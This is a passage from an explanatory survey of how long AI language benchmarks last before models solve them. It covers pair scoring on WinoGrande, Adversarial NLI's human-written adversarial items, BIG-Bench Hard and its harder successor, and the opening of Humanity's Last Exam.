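Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, doubted that high scores on Winograd-style tests showed common sense. They proposed giving credit only when a model answers both twins correctly, so a pair's score is the lower of its two sentence scores:

pair score = min(score of twin 1, score of twin 2)

Guessing then earns 25% instead of 50%, and a model that ignores the changed word earns nothing.

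RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande scored 78.3% on the full validation set. It scored 71.5% on the 568 questions that still had a twin, which implies about 84% on the questions without one. Those questions seem easier, perhaps because they contain cues that a twin would have cancelled out. Under pair scoring, the model scored 58.5%.

RoBERTa therefore got both answers right in 166 of the 284 pairs, one right in 74 and neither right in 44. The twin sentences in each pair have opposite answers, so getting exactly one right means choosing the same option both times. Changing the decisive word did not change RoBERTa's choice in those 74 pairs, about a quarter of the total.

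Pair scoring matters less as accuracy rises. ST-MoE missed about 49 validation questions. Even if every miss had been in a different pair, it would still have answered both questions correctly in about 83% of the pairs. GPT-4's score of 87.5% could fall much further under pair scoring if its mistakes were on questions with twins.

Elazar and colleagues also looked for remaining shortcuts by deleting both candidates from each sentence. The trophy sentence becomes "doesn't fit into because it is too large", which nobody could answer sensibly. RoBERTa still got 40% of the original Winograd pairs right, but only 31% of the WinoGrande pairs, which is barely above chance for a sample of this size. On this evidence, AFLite and the crowd workers' checks left fewer cues than the experts who wrote the original schemas by hand.

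The team also tested models without fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the right answer, hid the decisive word and had the model choose between the two possible words. In the trophy puzzle, the model had to complete "the trophy is too..." with "large" or "small". The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, chose the right word in 58.7% of WinoGrande puzzles but got both puzzles right in only 20.8% of pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing. The team concluded that models were learning to solve these puzzles from the training questions and had little common sense beforehand.

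That was a fair reading for the models tested, which all dated from 2018 or 2019, but it does not carry over well to larger ones. GPT-3 had already scored 70.2% on WinoGrande with no worked examples, and GPT-4 later scored 87.5% with five, far too few to teach a model facts about the world. Neither result used pair scoring, so the objection about twins still applies to both.

### The same questions in different words

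For WinoWhat, Gevers and colleagues reworded the validation questions so that the missing word came last. The trophy sentence, for example, might become "Because of its large size, the object that doesn't fit in the suitcase is the ___". Five language models generated versions of each sentence, and the researchers picked the best, then edited 433 of the chosen versions by hand. A model that understands the situation should do about as well on the new wording as on the old.

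All 18 models they tested did worse. The average fall was about nine points.

| Model | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 70% |
| LLaMA 1 65B | 77% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% |
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 52% |

Memorised questions do not seem to explain this. The public training data for the Pythia models contained none of the validation questions, yet the larger Pythia models lost eight to eleven points. LLaMA 1's training data contained 22 of them, mostly from academic papers that quoted examples, and the LLaMA 1 models did not do significantly better on those. The researchers also labelled and paraphrased 100 questions from the secret test set, and most models again did worse on the new wording.

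But the scoring method changed along with the wording. For the original questions, the researchers put each candidate into the blank and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the rest of the sentence. The reworded questions put the blank at the end, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the candidates themselves. A model may give "suitcase" a lower probability than "trophy" simply because it is a rarer word or because the model splits it into more pieces. Gevers and colleagues think the new method better measures whether a model has understood the reference. Even if they are right, part of the fall may come from the method rather than the new wording. Some may also come from poor paraphrases, since three annotators unanimously accepted only 85 of a sample of 100.

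The test set-up can affect a model's score more than paraphrasing does. Gemma 2 27B scored 66% on the original wording in WinoWhat, while Google had reported 83.7%. That gap is larger than the drop from paraphrasing for any of the 18 models. WinoWhat is good evidence that the open models of 2022 to 2024 depended on how a question was worded, but it included no frontier model.

### WinoGrande in 2026

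WinoGrande is still used to evaluate small models. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs*, from October 2026, compares models partly on their WinoGrande scores with five worked examples in the prompt. It takes these scores from the developers' own documentation for systems such as Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

Some models still fail a translated version. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) tested Icelandic language models on an Icelandic WinoGrande and found that those with up to 378 million parameters did no better than chance, while a model with a billion parameters was clearly above chance. Some of the other models had started from Ettin, an English model whose training data included WinoGrande's training questions. Training on the English questions can therefore raise a model's score on the Icelandic test, even after researchers remove the test questions from the Icelandic training text.

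Few WinoGrande results for frontier models are public. LLM Stats' *Winogrande* page still ranks GPT-4 first among 21 models and leaves out Claude 3 Opus. The leading models of 2026 are much more capable than either and would probably score above 94%, but without a dated result, we have only a lower bound on how long the test lasts against prompted models.

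## Inference examples people wrote to fool models (Adversarial NLI)

Nie and colleagues paid people to write hard questions for Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whereas SWAG and WinoGrande used classifiers to find them. Each ANLI item is a natural language inference problem, which pairs a passage with a hypothesis that is definitely true, definitely false or neither, given the passage.

In one item, a goose runs onto a rugby field, the players escort it off, and the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This is definitely true, but the model answered "neither". The writer suspected that the word "believed" had made the statement look uncertain.

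Adversarial NLI came out in October 2019. One of the highest published scores on its hardest part is 74.7%, from February 2022. Developers of leading models then largely stopped reporting results on the set, so public data doesn't show whether AI has solved it since.

### The collection loop

Each of the three rounds worked like this:

1. A crowd worker receives a passage and a target label, such as "definitely correct", and writes a hypothesis to fit.
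2. The adversary model labels the hypothesis, and the writer sees the probability it gave to each label.
3. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times per passage in round 1 and ten times in later rounds.
4. If the model is wrong, the writer explains why it might have failed. Other workers then check the label, and the writer earns a bonus if they confirm the error.
5. When the round ends, the team sets aside some of the confirmed errors as validation and test items. Most of the other items, including those the model got right, become training data for the next adversary.

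| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary model | BERT-Large | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models, retrained |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to articles |
| Attempts that produced a confirmed error | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average attempts per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

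In rounds 2 and 3, the software picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each attempt, so writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. The error rate rose slightly in round 3 because of the new kinds of passage. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell again, to 6.9%.

Many apparent model errors were not real ones. In round 3, the model disagreed with the writer on 17.5% of attempts, but other people confirmed only about half of these as model errors, down from 62% in round 1. As the models improved, a disagreement became more likely to mean that the writer was wrong or the item was unclear.

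The kinds of question changed too. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had a linguist label all 3,200 validation items by the type of reasoning they require. Reasoning about numbers, such as working out someone's age from two dates, mattered in 41% of round 1 items but only 20% of round 3 items. The adversary may have become harder to fool with numbers after training on the earlier rounds. The change of passages must also have contributed, because Wikipedia articles contain many more dates than short stories do. The share of items that depend on outside knowledge or plausibility rose from 58% to 64%.

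### Scores at release

Each label is correct for a third of the test items, so guessing scores about 33%.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (round 1 adversary) | Two ordinary inference sets | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | The same two sets | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| RoBERTa (round 3 adversary) | Three ordinary sets, ANLI rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
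| BERT | Three ordinary sets, all of ANLI | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| RoBERTa | Three ordinary sets, all of ANLI | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| XLNet | Three ordinary sets, all of ANLI | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |

BERT scored zero on round 1 by design, because the test includes only items it had gotten wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the same data, got nearly half of them right, so those items exposed a weakness in BERT that a slightly newer model did not share. On round 3, which people wrote to fool RoBERTa models, RoBERTa scored well below chance.

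After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 44.4% on round 3. XLNet, a language model with a different design, scored highest, at 48.3%. BERT scored almost the same as RoBERTa, although RoBERTa is about five points better on ordinary inference items. The choice of adversary therefore lowered RoBERTa's score, as it had on the filtered sets that Phang and colleagues studied.

Nie and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa model on the hypotheses alone, and it scored 49.7% on round 1 and 42.8% on round 3. Both scores are above chance, so the writers' wording still contained some cues to the answer. On round 3, reading the passage as well added less than two points, so the best models of 2019 were getting almost nothing from it.

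### From 48% to 75%

In May 2020, Brown and colleagues found that all the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored at chance on ANLI. With worked examples in the prompt, the largest version closed almost half the gap between chance and the best fine-tuned score on round 3, which puts it at about 40%. That is slightly below RoBERTa's score without the passages. Williams and colleagues took GPT-3's result as a sign that ANLI "may require radically new ideas".

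Within two years, *ST-MoE* reported that its larger, fine-tuned model had raised the record on the round 3 test set from 53.4% to 74.7%. The same model passed the human baseline on WinoGrande. It uses only some of its parameters for each word, so it needs about as much computing as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters.

Prompted models had barely improved. The same paper lists Google's GLaM, a large language model from 2021, at 40.9% on round 3 with no worked examples. The gap between fine-tuned and prompted scores was therefore about 34 points, compared with six or seven points on HellaSwag and WinoGrande in 2020.

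In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six open models from the Llama and Mistral families, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. All six were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They did poorly on round 3 without worked examples. One example helped considerably, and the benefit levelled off at around ten. None of the models scored above 70%.

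Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing the boundary on Natural Language Inference*, asked models to write out their reasoning before choosing a label. Qwen2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 66.1% on round 3 this way. The team then trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. For each item, the model writes a group of answers with reasoning, and each answer *i* receives an advantage:

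advantage of *i* = reward of *i* − average reward of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 (1 − 0.25) and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 (0 − 0.25). If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The team therefore trained only on items from round 3's training data that a smaller Qwen model had missed.

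The training raised the score to 72.2%. Miralles-González and colleagues present this as far above the previous best of 47.7%, but their comparison leaves out ST-MoE's 74.7% from three years earlier. With 1,200 test items, chance could explain the difference between 72.2% and 74.7%. The researchers also tried to reproduce record ANLI results reported in a 2023 paper, and got much lower scores.

The most recent results are from November 2026. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six small and mid-size open models on round 3. The best was Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, which had a macro-F1 score of 66.8. Macro-F1 averages performance over the three labels and is usually close to accuracy when the labels are equally common. The score is from the best of several prompt designs, so it may be slightly high.

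| Date | Model | Kind of score | Round 3 score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | XLNet | Fine-tuned | 48.3% | Nie and colleagues |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Prompted | About 40% (validation set) | Brown and colleagues |
| 2021 | GLaM | Prompted | 40.9% | *ST-MoE* |
| February 2022 | ST-MoE | Fine-tuned | 74.7% | *ST-MoE* |
| November 2024 | Best of six base models | Prompted | No higher than 70% (validation set) | Madaan and colleagues |
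| 2025 | Qwen2.5 32B | Prompted, with reasoning | 66.1% | Miralles-González and colleagues |
| 2025 | Qwen2.5 32B | Fine-tuned by reinforcement learning | 72.2% | Miralles-González and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Gemma 3 27B | Prompted | 66.8 (macro-F1) | Perez and colleagues |

None of these is a frontier reasoning model. Nobody appears to have published a round 3 score for one from 2025 or 2026.

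### Why developers stopped reporting ANLI

Developers dropped ANLI when prompted models were still far from solving it, although they usually drop a test when their models have nearly solved it, as they did with HellaSwag. ANLI certainly became rare in release papers for large language models. Madaan and colleagues say that GPT-3's was the only such paper to include any natural language inference test, but GLaM's developers also reported ANLI scores.

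The set was still informative in the 2024 tests, where larger models clearly outscored smaller ones. When the team trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch, its ANLI score began to rise after 250 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and passed that of a fine-tuned BERT after 500 billion. The models did not seem to have memorised the answers. Nearly every item shared some text with the training data, probably because the passages came from public sources, but the team found no sign that the overlap raised scores.

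A more likely reason is that developers had few ANLI results worth reporting in the years when they were choosing their standard tests. Every GPT-3 model except the largest scored at chance, so a developer comparing small or mid-size models would have seen little difference between their scores. By the time prompted models could do the task, the field's attention had moved elsewhere. Miralles-González and colleagues attribute this to a focus on mathematics and programming.

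### The missing human baseline

The ANLI paper does not report human accuracy on the test. The closest figure is how often the workers who checked the items agreed with the writer's label, which was 86.1% in round 1 and 83.9% in round 3. The rate was about 85% for the two ordinary inference sets.

This figure is a poor substitute for a human baseline. It appears to cover only the validation and test items, which were kept only if at least two of their two or three workers agreed, so it could not have fallen below 67%, however confusing the original items were. It also counts each worker separately, while the baselines for HellaSwag and WinoGrande used majority votes, which made them higher. A majority vote on ANLI would match nearly every label, because the team used such a vote to select the items.

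### Disputed labels, prompting and real difficulty

Writers trying to fool a model may produce ambiguous items, on which people would also disagree. Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, point out that the checking step could have the opposite effect, by removing ambiguous items that a good test should contain. They compared a model trained only on ANLI with one trained on ordinary inference data, using items that 100 people had labelled. The two were about equally accurate, but the ANLI model was much too confident on items that had divided people. This suggests that it had seen few ambiguous items in training, although ANLI also differs from the ordinary sets in its passages and size.

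The expert annotation points the same way. Williams and colleagues found wrong labels on about 2.2% of round 3 items. In the first version of their paper, they judged about 3% of ANLI items to have more than one reasonable label, and Li and Michael cite a later figure of about 5%. With the higher figure, and even odds on the ambiguous items, the score ceiling is

1 − 0.022 − 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 95%.

That is 20 points above ST-MoE's score. The estimate depends heavily on one linguist's judgment, and ordinary readers may disagree more often. But even if the ceiling were as low as the checkers' 83.9% agreement, ST-MoE would be nine points below it.

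Some answers have also gone out of date. One round 2 item describes the 2004 horror film *Toolbox Murders*, a remake of a 1978 film of the same name. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is "both 41 years old and 15 years old". The answer key labels this definitely true, which it was in 2019. A model that answers correctly for 2026 would reject the statement and lose a point. Items like this are probably less common in round 3, where fewer hypotheses mention times or numbers.

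Prompting also accounts for part of the low scores. In the tests by Perez and colleagues, adding worked examples raised the six models' scores by 2.4 to 6.8 points. Miralles-González and colleagues compressed most of their models to save memory, which alone lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's round 3 score from 58.5% to 53.6%. Their 32-billion-parameter model was also compressed, so the full version might have scored higher than 66.1%.

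Examples may help by showing a model where the annotators drew the line between "definitely" and "neither". In one item, a motorcyclist collides with a lamppost, and the hypothesis is that the lamppost was stationary. The correct answer in the key is "definitely true", even though the passage never mentions this. In another, a man gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave "some" of it. The keyed answer is "definitely false", because "some" suggests "not all", though a logician would call the hypothesis true. A model could understand both passages perfectly and still get these items wrong. Fine-tuning on thousands of ANLI items teaches such conventions, which may partly explain why fine-tuned models were so far ahead.

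Even so, much of the difficulty was real for the models tested. ST-MoE still missed a quarter of round 3 after training on inference data. With the same prompts and no worked examples, the Gemma 3 models in Perez and colleagues' tests scored 46.5 with 4 billion parameters and 60.0 with 27 billion. Faulty labels would affect both models, so they cannot explain that gap.

For the leading models of 2026, disputed labels may be the main remaining problem. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) tested three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on an ordinary inference set with many labels per item. With the loosest requirement for agreement among labellers, the models scored 68% to 72%. On the items with the strongest agreement, they scored 98% to 100% without using their reasoning mode. Madaan and colleagues checked 40 mistakes that Llama 3.1 405B made on the same kind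 of data and found that every item was open to interpretation to some degree. Nobody wrote those items to fool a model, so the results do not carry over directly to ANLI, but they make it likely that a current frontier model would score well above 75% on round 3.

### A target that was supposed to keep moving

Nie and colleagues wanted a benchmark that would outlast its predecessors. Facebook AI's announcement of ANLI, *Introducing a new large scale dynamic data set*, gives the same aim. The plan was to keep collecting new items written against each new model indefinitely, giving the field a "moving post" instead of a fixed test that would eventually saturate. If models solved the published rounds quickly, Nie and colleagues wrote, "we will always be able to collect a new round".

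Researchers later collected more inference items through Dynabench, a platform for writing questions against live models. But the papers from 2024, 2025 and 2026 still use round 3 from 2019. A fixed test is more convenient because anyone can run it and compare the result with older scores, whereas a new round requires retesting every earlier model.

At round 3's average of 284 seconds per confirmed error, writing 1,200 new test items would have taken only about 95 hours, plus the time for checking. Fooling stronger models would have taken longer. Retraining is a bigger obstacle, because researchers must train the model for each new round themselves, and outsiders cannot do that with the leading companies' models.

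The frozen ANLI test measures whether newer models such as GPT-3 or Qwen can answer questions that fooled RoBERTa in 2019, not how easily a writer could find their own weaknesses. The two measurements can be very different even for the same model. The model that writers tried to fool in round 3 scored 20.4% on the frozen test, yet people confirmed errors on only 8.6% of the attempts to fool it. A newer model could score high on the old items and still make many mistakes that a determined writer could find in ten attempts. Only a new round of writing would show this. The longest such experiment ran for twenty rounds and used models that its researchers could retrain.

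### A lower bound on the lifetime

ANLI is a censored case under every rule, meaning no model has been recorded solving it. It has no proper human baseline, and no score in the record above reaches the checkers' 83.9% agreement, let alone 90% or the estimated ceiling of 95%. The leading models' scores have not clustered near the ceiling either.

Adversarial NLI lasted at least two years and four months, based on the February 2022 score of ST-MoE, one of the strongest fine-tuned systems of its time. The minimum rises to five years and one month if the November 2024 tests of prompted base models count as tests of leading models. This longer figure is less certain because Llama 3.1 405B answered without a chain of thought, and a reasoning model of the same period might have scored higher.

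The November 2026 results show that round 3 is still hard for models with up to 30 billion parameters. They don't extend the bound to seven years, because a much stronger model may have passed any of these thresholds without anyone publishing the score.

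## Tasks selected because models failed them (BIG-Bench Hard)

BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 reasoning tasks on which AI models had done worse than the average person. Suzgun, Scales and colleagues released it in October 2022 with the paper *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*. The paper reported that one model beat the average person on 17 of the 23 tasks when its prompt included examples of written reasoning.

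### Choosing the tasks

Researchers had already run GPT-3, PaLM and several internal Google models on the BIG-Bench tasks. Suzgun and colleagues went through the results and, as Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) explain in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, dropped any task that

- had more than three subtasks,
- had fewer than 103 examples (three for the prompt and 100 for testing),
- had no scores from human raters,
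- needed scoring more complicated than multiple choice or an exact match with the key, or
- had a model score above the average rater's.

The last criterion makes BIG-Bench Hard a failure set. Some of the remaining tasks are about language, such as spotting sarcasm, and others resemble small computer programs, such as sorting words. The team kept up to 250 questions per task, 6,511 in all.

The average rater scored 67.7% across the 23 tasks, a lower human baseline than the majority votes used for HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Suzgun and colleagues also report the best rater's score on each task, which averages 94.4%.

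### One question with and without chain of thought

One task, Boolean Expressions, is about true-or-false logic. A typical question is whether "not ( ( not not True ) )" is true or false, where each "not" reverses the value that follows it.

With answer-only prompting, the model sees three example questions with only their answers. It must then answer "True" or "False" without first writing out any intermediate results.

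With chain-of-thought prompting, the three solved questions include the reasoning, and the model continues in the same style. For this expression, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Brackets come first, and "not" comes before "and" and "or".
2. Call the part inside the brackets A. The whole expression is then "not A", and A is "not not True".
3. "Not True" is False, so A is "not False", which is True.
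4. "Not A" is therefore "not True", which is False.

No step is hard, and once the model has written that A is True, it can refer back to that result when working out the next line.

### Solved on the day of release

Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code, averaged 56.6% with answer-only prompts and beat the average rater on five tasks. With chain of thought, Codex averaged 73.9% and beat the average rater on 17 tasks, while PaLM beat the average rater on ten.

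Codex had already beaten the average human rater's overall score when BIG-Bench Hard was published. The tasks had been selected because other models failed them, which may explain why Codex passed five without writing out its reasoning. Its other gains came from changing the prompt, so part of the failure recorded in BIG-Bench was due to how researchers had prompted the models.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* had also described the remedy in January 2022, nine months before the test set came out. It predicted that the method would help most with large models, on hard problems that take several steps and where making models bigger had brought little improvement. Selecting the tasks that large models failed when answering directly was a good way to collect such problems.

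Schaeffer and colleagues found, however, that Codex improved greatly on the algorithmic tasks but improved only modestly or got worse on the language tasks. It still scored below the average human rater on six tasks, so a rule requiring a model to pass all 23 would not have been met in 2022.

The reason the worked examples helped so much is less clear. Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote them so that the reasoning was nonsense but the final answers were still correct. In one, "not not True" became "not True" on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives. Codex did almost as well with these examples as with valid ones, and better than with answers alone. At least three of the original prompts already contained mistakes, including a line that gave −61 × −3 as 123.

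Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that valid reasoning in the prompt was not the main cause of the gains. But they changed only the examples and measured only the final answers. A faulty example may have led Codex to work in steps, and the steps it then generated may have been correct.

*Chain of Code* (2023) again improved results by changing how the model works through a problem. The model writes its reasoning as a program, ordinary software runs the lines it can, and the model works out the rest. This method scored 84% on BIG-Bench Hard, 12 points more than chain of thought.

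### Answering directly is still hard in 2026

*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found that current models often reason even when told to give only the final answer. Its main group of open models wrote more than a few words on 32% of BIG-Bench Hard questions. In a sample of these longer replies, 44% contained a real reasoning step.

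To force a direct answer, the researchers wrote the opening of the reply themselves and cut the model off after 16 tokens. On Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model tested with its reasoning mode off, chain of thought raised the BIG-Bench Hard score by 8.0 points compared with asking for a direct answer, and by 16.2 points compared with forcing one. These figures come from only 100 questions.

Codex gained 17.3 points from chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. Its baseline was probably close to one where the model is forced to answer without reasoning first, because the solved examples in its prompt gave only the answers. On school mathematics problems, Ariel and colleagues found that five such examples cut the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%.

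So even a much stronger model appears to need written steps for many of these questions, but models now take those steps without a special prompt. According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users turn reasoning off. A new set of tasks that models fail is therefore unlikely to become much easier suddenly for the same reason, though some other change in how people use models could have a similar effect.

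### From 74% to 93%

The later scores below come from Google's and Anthropic's own release reports. All the chain-of-thought scores used three worked examples.

| Date | Model | Prompt | BIG-Bench Hard score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Codex | Answer only | 56.6% | Suzgun and colleagues |
| October 2022 | Codex | Chain of thought | 73.9% | Suzgun and colleagues |
| May 2023 | PaLM 2 | Chain of thought | 78.1% | Google |
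| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | Chain of thought | 83.6% | Google |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Chain of thought | 86.8% | Anthropic |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chain of thought | 93.1% | Anthropic |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet still ranks first on Codesota's *BIG-Bench Hard*, a list of published scores. Codesota attributes the model's score to the October 2024 version, but Anthropic reported the same score when it first released the model in June 2024.

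That is 1.3 points below the best raters' 94.4%. The margin of error on 6,511 questions is only about 0.6 points, so chance in the choice of questions does not explain the difference. But the best-rater figure is a strange target because it combines the top score from each task. Perhaps no single person could have reached it, and picking the top scorer raises the figure partly through luck. If ten equally able people each answer 20 questions, with an 85% chance of getting any one right, the best of the ten will score about 96% on average.

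| Stopping rule | First system to meet it | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score above the average rater | Codex with chain of thought, October 2022 | Zero |
| Score above 90% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1 year 8 months |
| Overall score above the best raters | None by June 2024 | At least 1 year 8 months |

### Whether BIG-Bench Hard is saturated

Researchers disagree about whether BIG-Bench Hard is saturated. Kazemi and colleagues consider it saturated and built a harder successor for that reason. Akhtar and colleagues cite it and ARC-AGI as sets that remain unsaturated despite years of use.

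Kazemi and colleagues call a test set saturated when little room for improvement is left, so one very good model is enough to saturate it. Leading models had passed 90% overall on BIG-Bench Hard and had near-perfect scores on many of its tasks.

Akhtar and colleagues' index depends instead on whether chance could explain the gap between the first and fifth models on record, and they count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation. They replace the number of questions with its square root so that huge test sets do not dominate the results. BIG-Bench Hard's 6,511 questions then count as about 81, which makes it easier for the set to qualify as saturated.

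Even with that adjustment, the index reaches 0.7 only if the fifth-best model is close behind the leader. If the leader scores 93.1%, the fifth must score about 90.5%. If the fifth were Claude 3 Opus, at 86.8%, the index would be only about 0.17.

A gap that wide may be due more to which models are on the list than to the test. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that many leaderboards are out of date and leave out new models. Developers largely stopped reporting BIG-Bench Hard once their models passed 90%, and the top two entries on Codesota's list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024. If nobody adds newer scores, the gap will remain and the set will still look unsaturated.

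More recent tests support Kazemi and colleagues' view. *General365* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models on BIG-Bench Hard and on the researchers' own set of everyday reasoning problems. They describe BIG-Bench Hard as saturated and found that their own set separated strong models from weak ones much better. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro often needed fewer than 2,000 tokens for a BIG-Bench Hard question, but over 13,000 for a *General365* problem.

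Liu and colleagues also found that BIG-Bench Hard is very repetitive. They paired questions with their closest neighbours and had Gemini 3 Pro rate how similar the reasoning was, from 0 to 5. Of the BIG-Bench Hard questions tested, 77.8% were rated 5, meaning essentially identical reasoning. The average was 4.71, compared with 2.16 for General365. The comparison favours General365, because the team checked its diversity only on the original problems, not on the three variants it made of each. Still, BIG-Bench Hard's 6,511 questions are built from so few patterns that a model can gain many points by learning one of them.

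BIG-Bench Hard is therefore probably saturated for frontier models under both definitions. Testing the five best models of late 2026 on it would confirm or refute this, but there is little incentive to do so when harder sets are available.

### A harder replacement for every task

Kazemi and colleagues at Google DeepMind released BIG-Bench Extra Hard in February 2025. It replaces each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with a harder one that tests a similar skill. In one original task, the model picks the phrase whose adjectives are in the usual English order, such as "big red car" over "red big car". In the new version, the model has to work out an invented adjective order from examples. Other tasks, according to *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026), involve long chains of deduction or keeping track of objects and times through a long text. Each task has 200 questions except one, which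 has 120.

Two reference models had to score below 70% on every task: Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and Gemini Thinking Experimental, which reasoned at length before answering. Because the tasks had to be difficult for these two models, their scores on the finished set may be too low to compare fairly with those of other models.

Most test sets report the plain average over questions or tasks. Kazemi and colleagues chose a harmonic mean, which is much more sensitive to a model's worst tasks. Because a score of zero would make it impossible to calculate, they first add one point to each task's accuracy *a*:

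adjusted harmonic mean = 23 ÷ [1/(*a*₁ + 1) + 1/(*a*₂ + 1) + ... + 1/(*a*₂₃ + 1)]

If a model scores 70% on 22 tasks and 0% on the last, its plain average is 67%, but its adjusted harmonic mean is about 18%. A model can do well on this measure only if it has no serious weakness, which suits a test of general reasoning. But one badly failed task can hide large gains on all the others.

At release, the best general-purpose model scored a harmonic mean of 9.8%, and the best reasoning model scored 44.8%. Extended reasoning made a large difference, as it had in 2022, but this time it was not enough to solve the set.

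### Scores in 2026

The highest published score is 74.4%, which Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives for Gemma 4 31B with reasoning switched on. Gemma 3 27B, an earlier model of similar size, scored 19.3%. Gemma 4 31B is an open model from Google and was available by early April, when Artificial Analysis (2026) reviewed it.

These are plain averages over all the questions, so 74.4% isn't comparable with the 44.8% from 2025, which is a harmonic mean. Gemma 4's harmonic mean depends on how evenly its mistakes are spread across tasks. If its 74.4% came from scoring 5% on one task and the same higher score on each of the others, its harmonic mean would be about 51%. With two tasks at 5%, it would be about 39%, lower than the best score at release.

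The two averages can be far apart for weaker open models. The last column gives the share of replies from which the researchers' software could not extract an answer.

| Model | Plain average | Harmonic mean | No answer extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 20.2% | 5.3% | 49.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.1% | 4.0% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 17.2% | 5.5% | 34.9% |

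In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, published in June 2026, Llama and GPT-OSS have similar plain averages for different reasons. Llama nearly always gave an answer, and about 21% of its answers were right. GPT-OSS gave a readable answer less than half the time, but about 46% of those were right. The questions GPT-OSS answered readably may have been easier, so the two percentages don't rank the models fairly. But they show that a low score can come from replies without a usable answer as well as from bad reasoning.

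*Pinocchio* (September 2026) reported that strong models scored about 50%, far below Gemma 4's result. The lower figure may reflect older models or a different average.

Gemma 4 31B is not a frontier model. In June 2026 it ranked 43rd on Arena, a site where people compare models' replies without knowing which model wrote them. The strongest models would probably beat its 74.4% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, but few developers publish a score for that test. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues, whose tests included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, still described it as a substantial challenge. If that means no leading model had passed 90%, the set had lasted at least 14 months.

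## Exam questions kept only if leading models missed them (Humanity's Last Exam)

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in over a hundred academic subjects. One question is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another requires translating an inscription from a Roman tombstone.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released the exam in January 2025, when the best models scored below 10%. By November 2026 the highest reported score was 74.2%. Experts dispute many of the official answers, so it is unclear how much higher a model could score.

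### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe how a question got into the exam:

1. An expert writes a question with a short, checkable answer and a detailed solution. The answer must not be easy to find online.
2. Several frontier models try the question. It goes forward if they can't solve it. A multiple-choice question goes forward if the models do worse on average than random guessing.
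3. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field score the question and suggest improvements.
4. The organisers and a second group of reviewers pick the final questions from those with good scores.

Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts at step 2, and about 13,000 questions passed.

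The first version of the exam had 3,000 questions. Scale AI then ran a bounty for finding errors until 21 March 2025, and the revised version has 2,500 questions. According to Scale Labs, 14% of these include an image and 24% are multiple choice. The makers also hold back a private set of questions to check whether a model has memorised the public ones.

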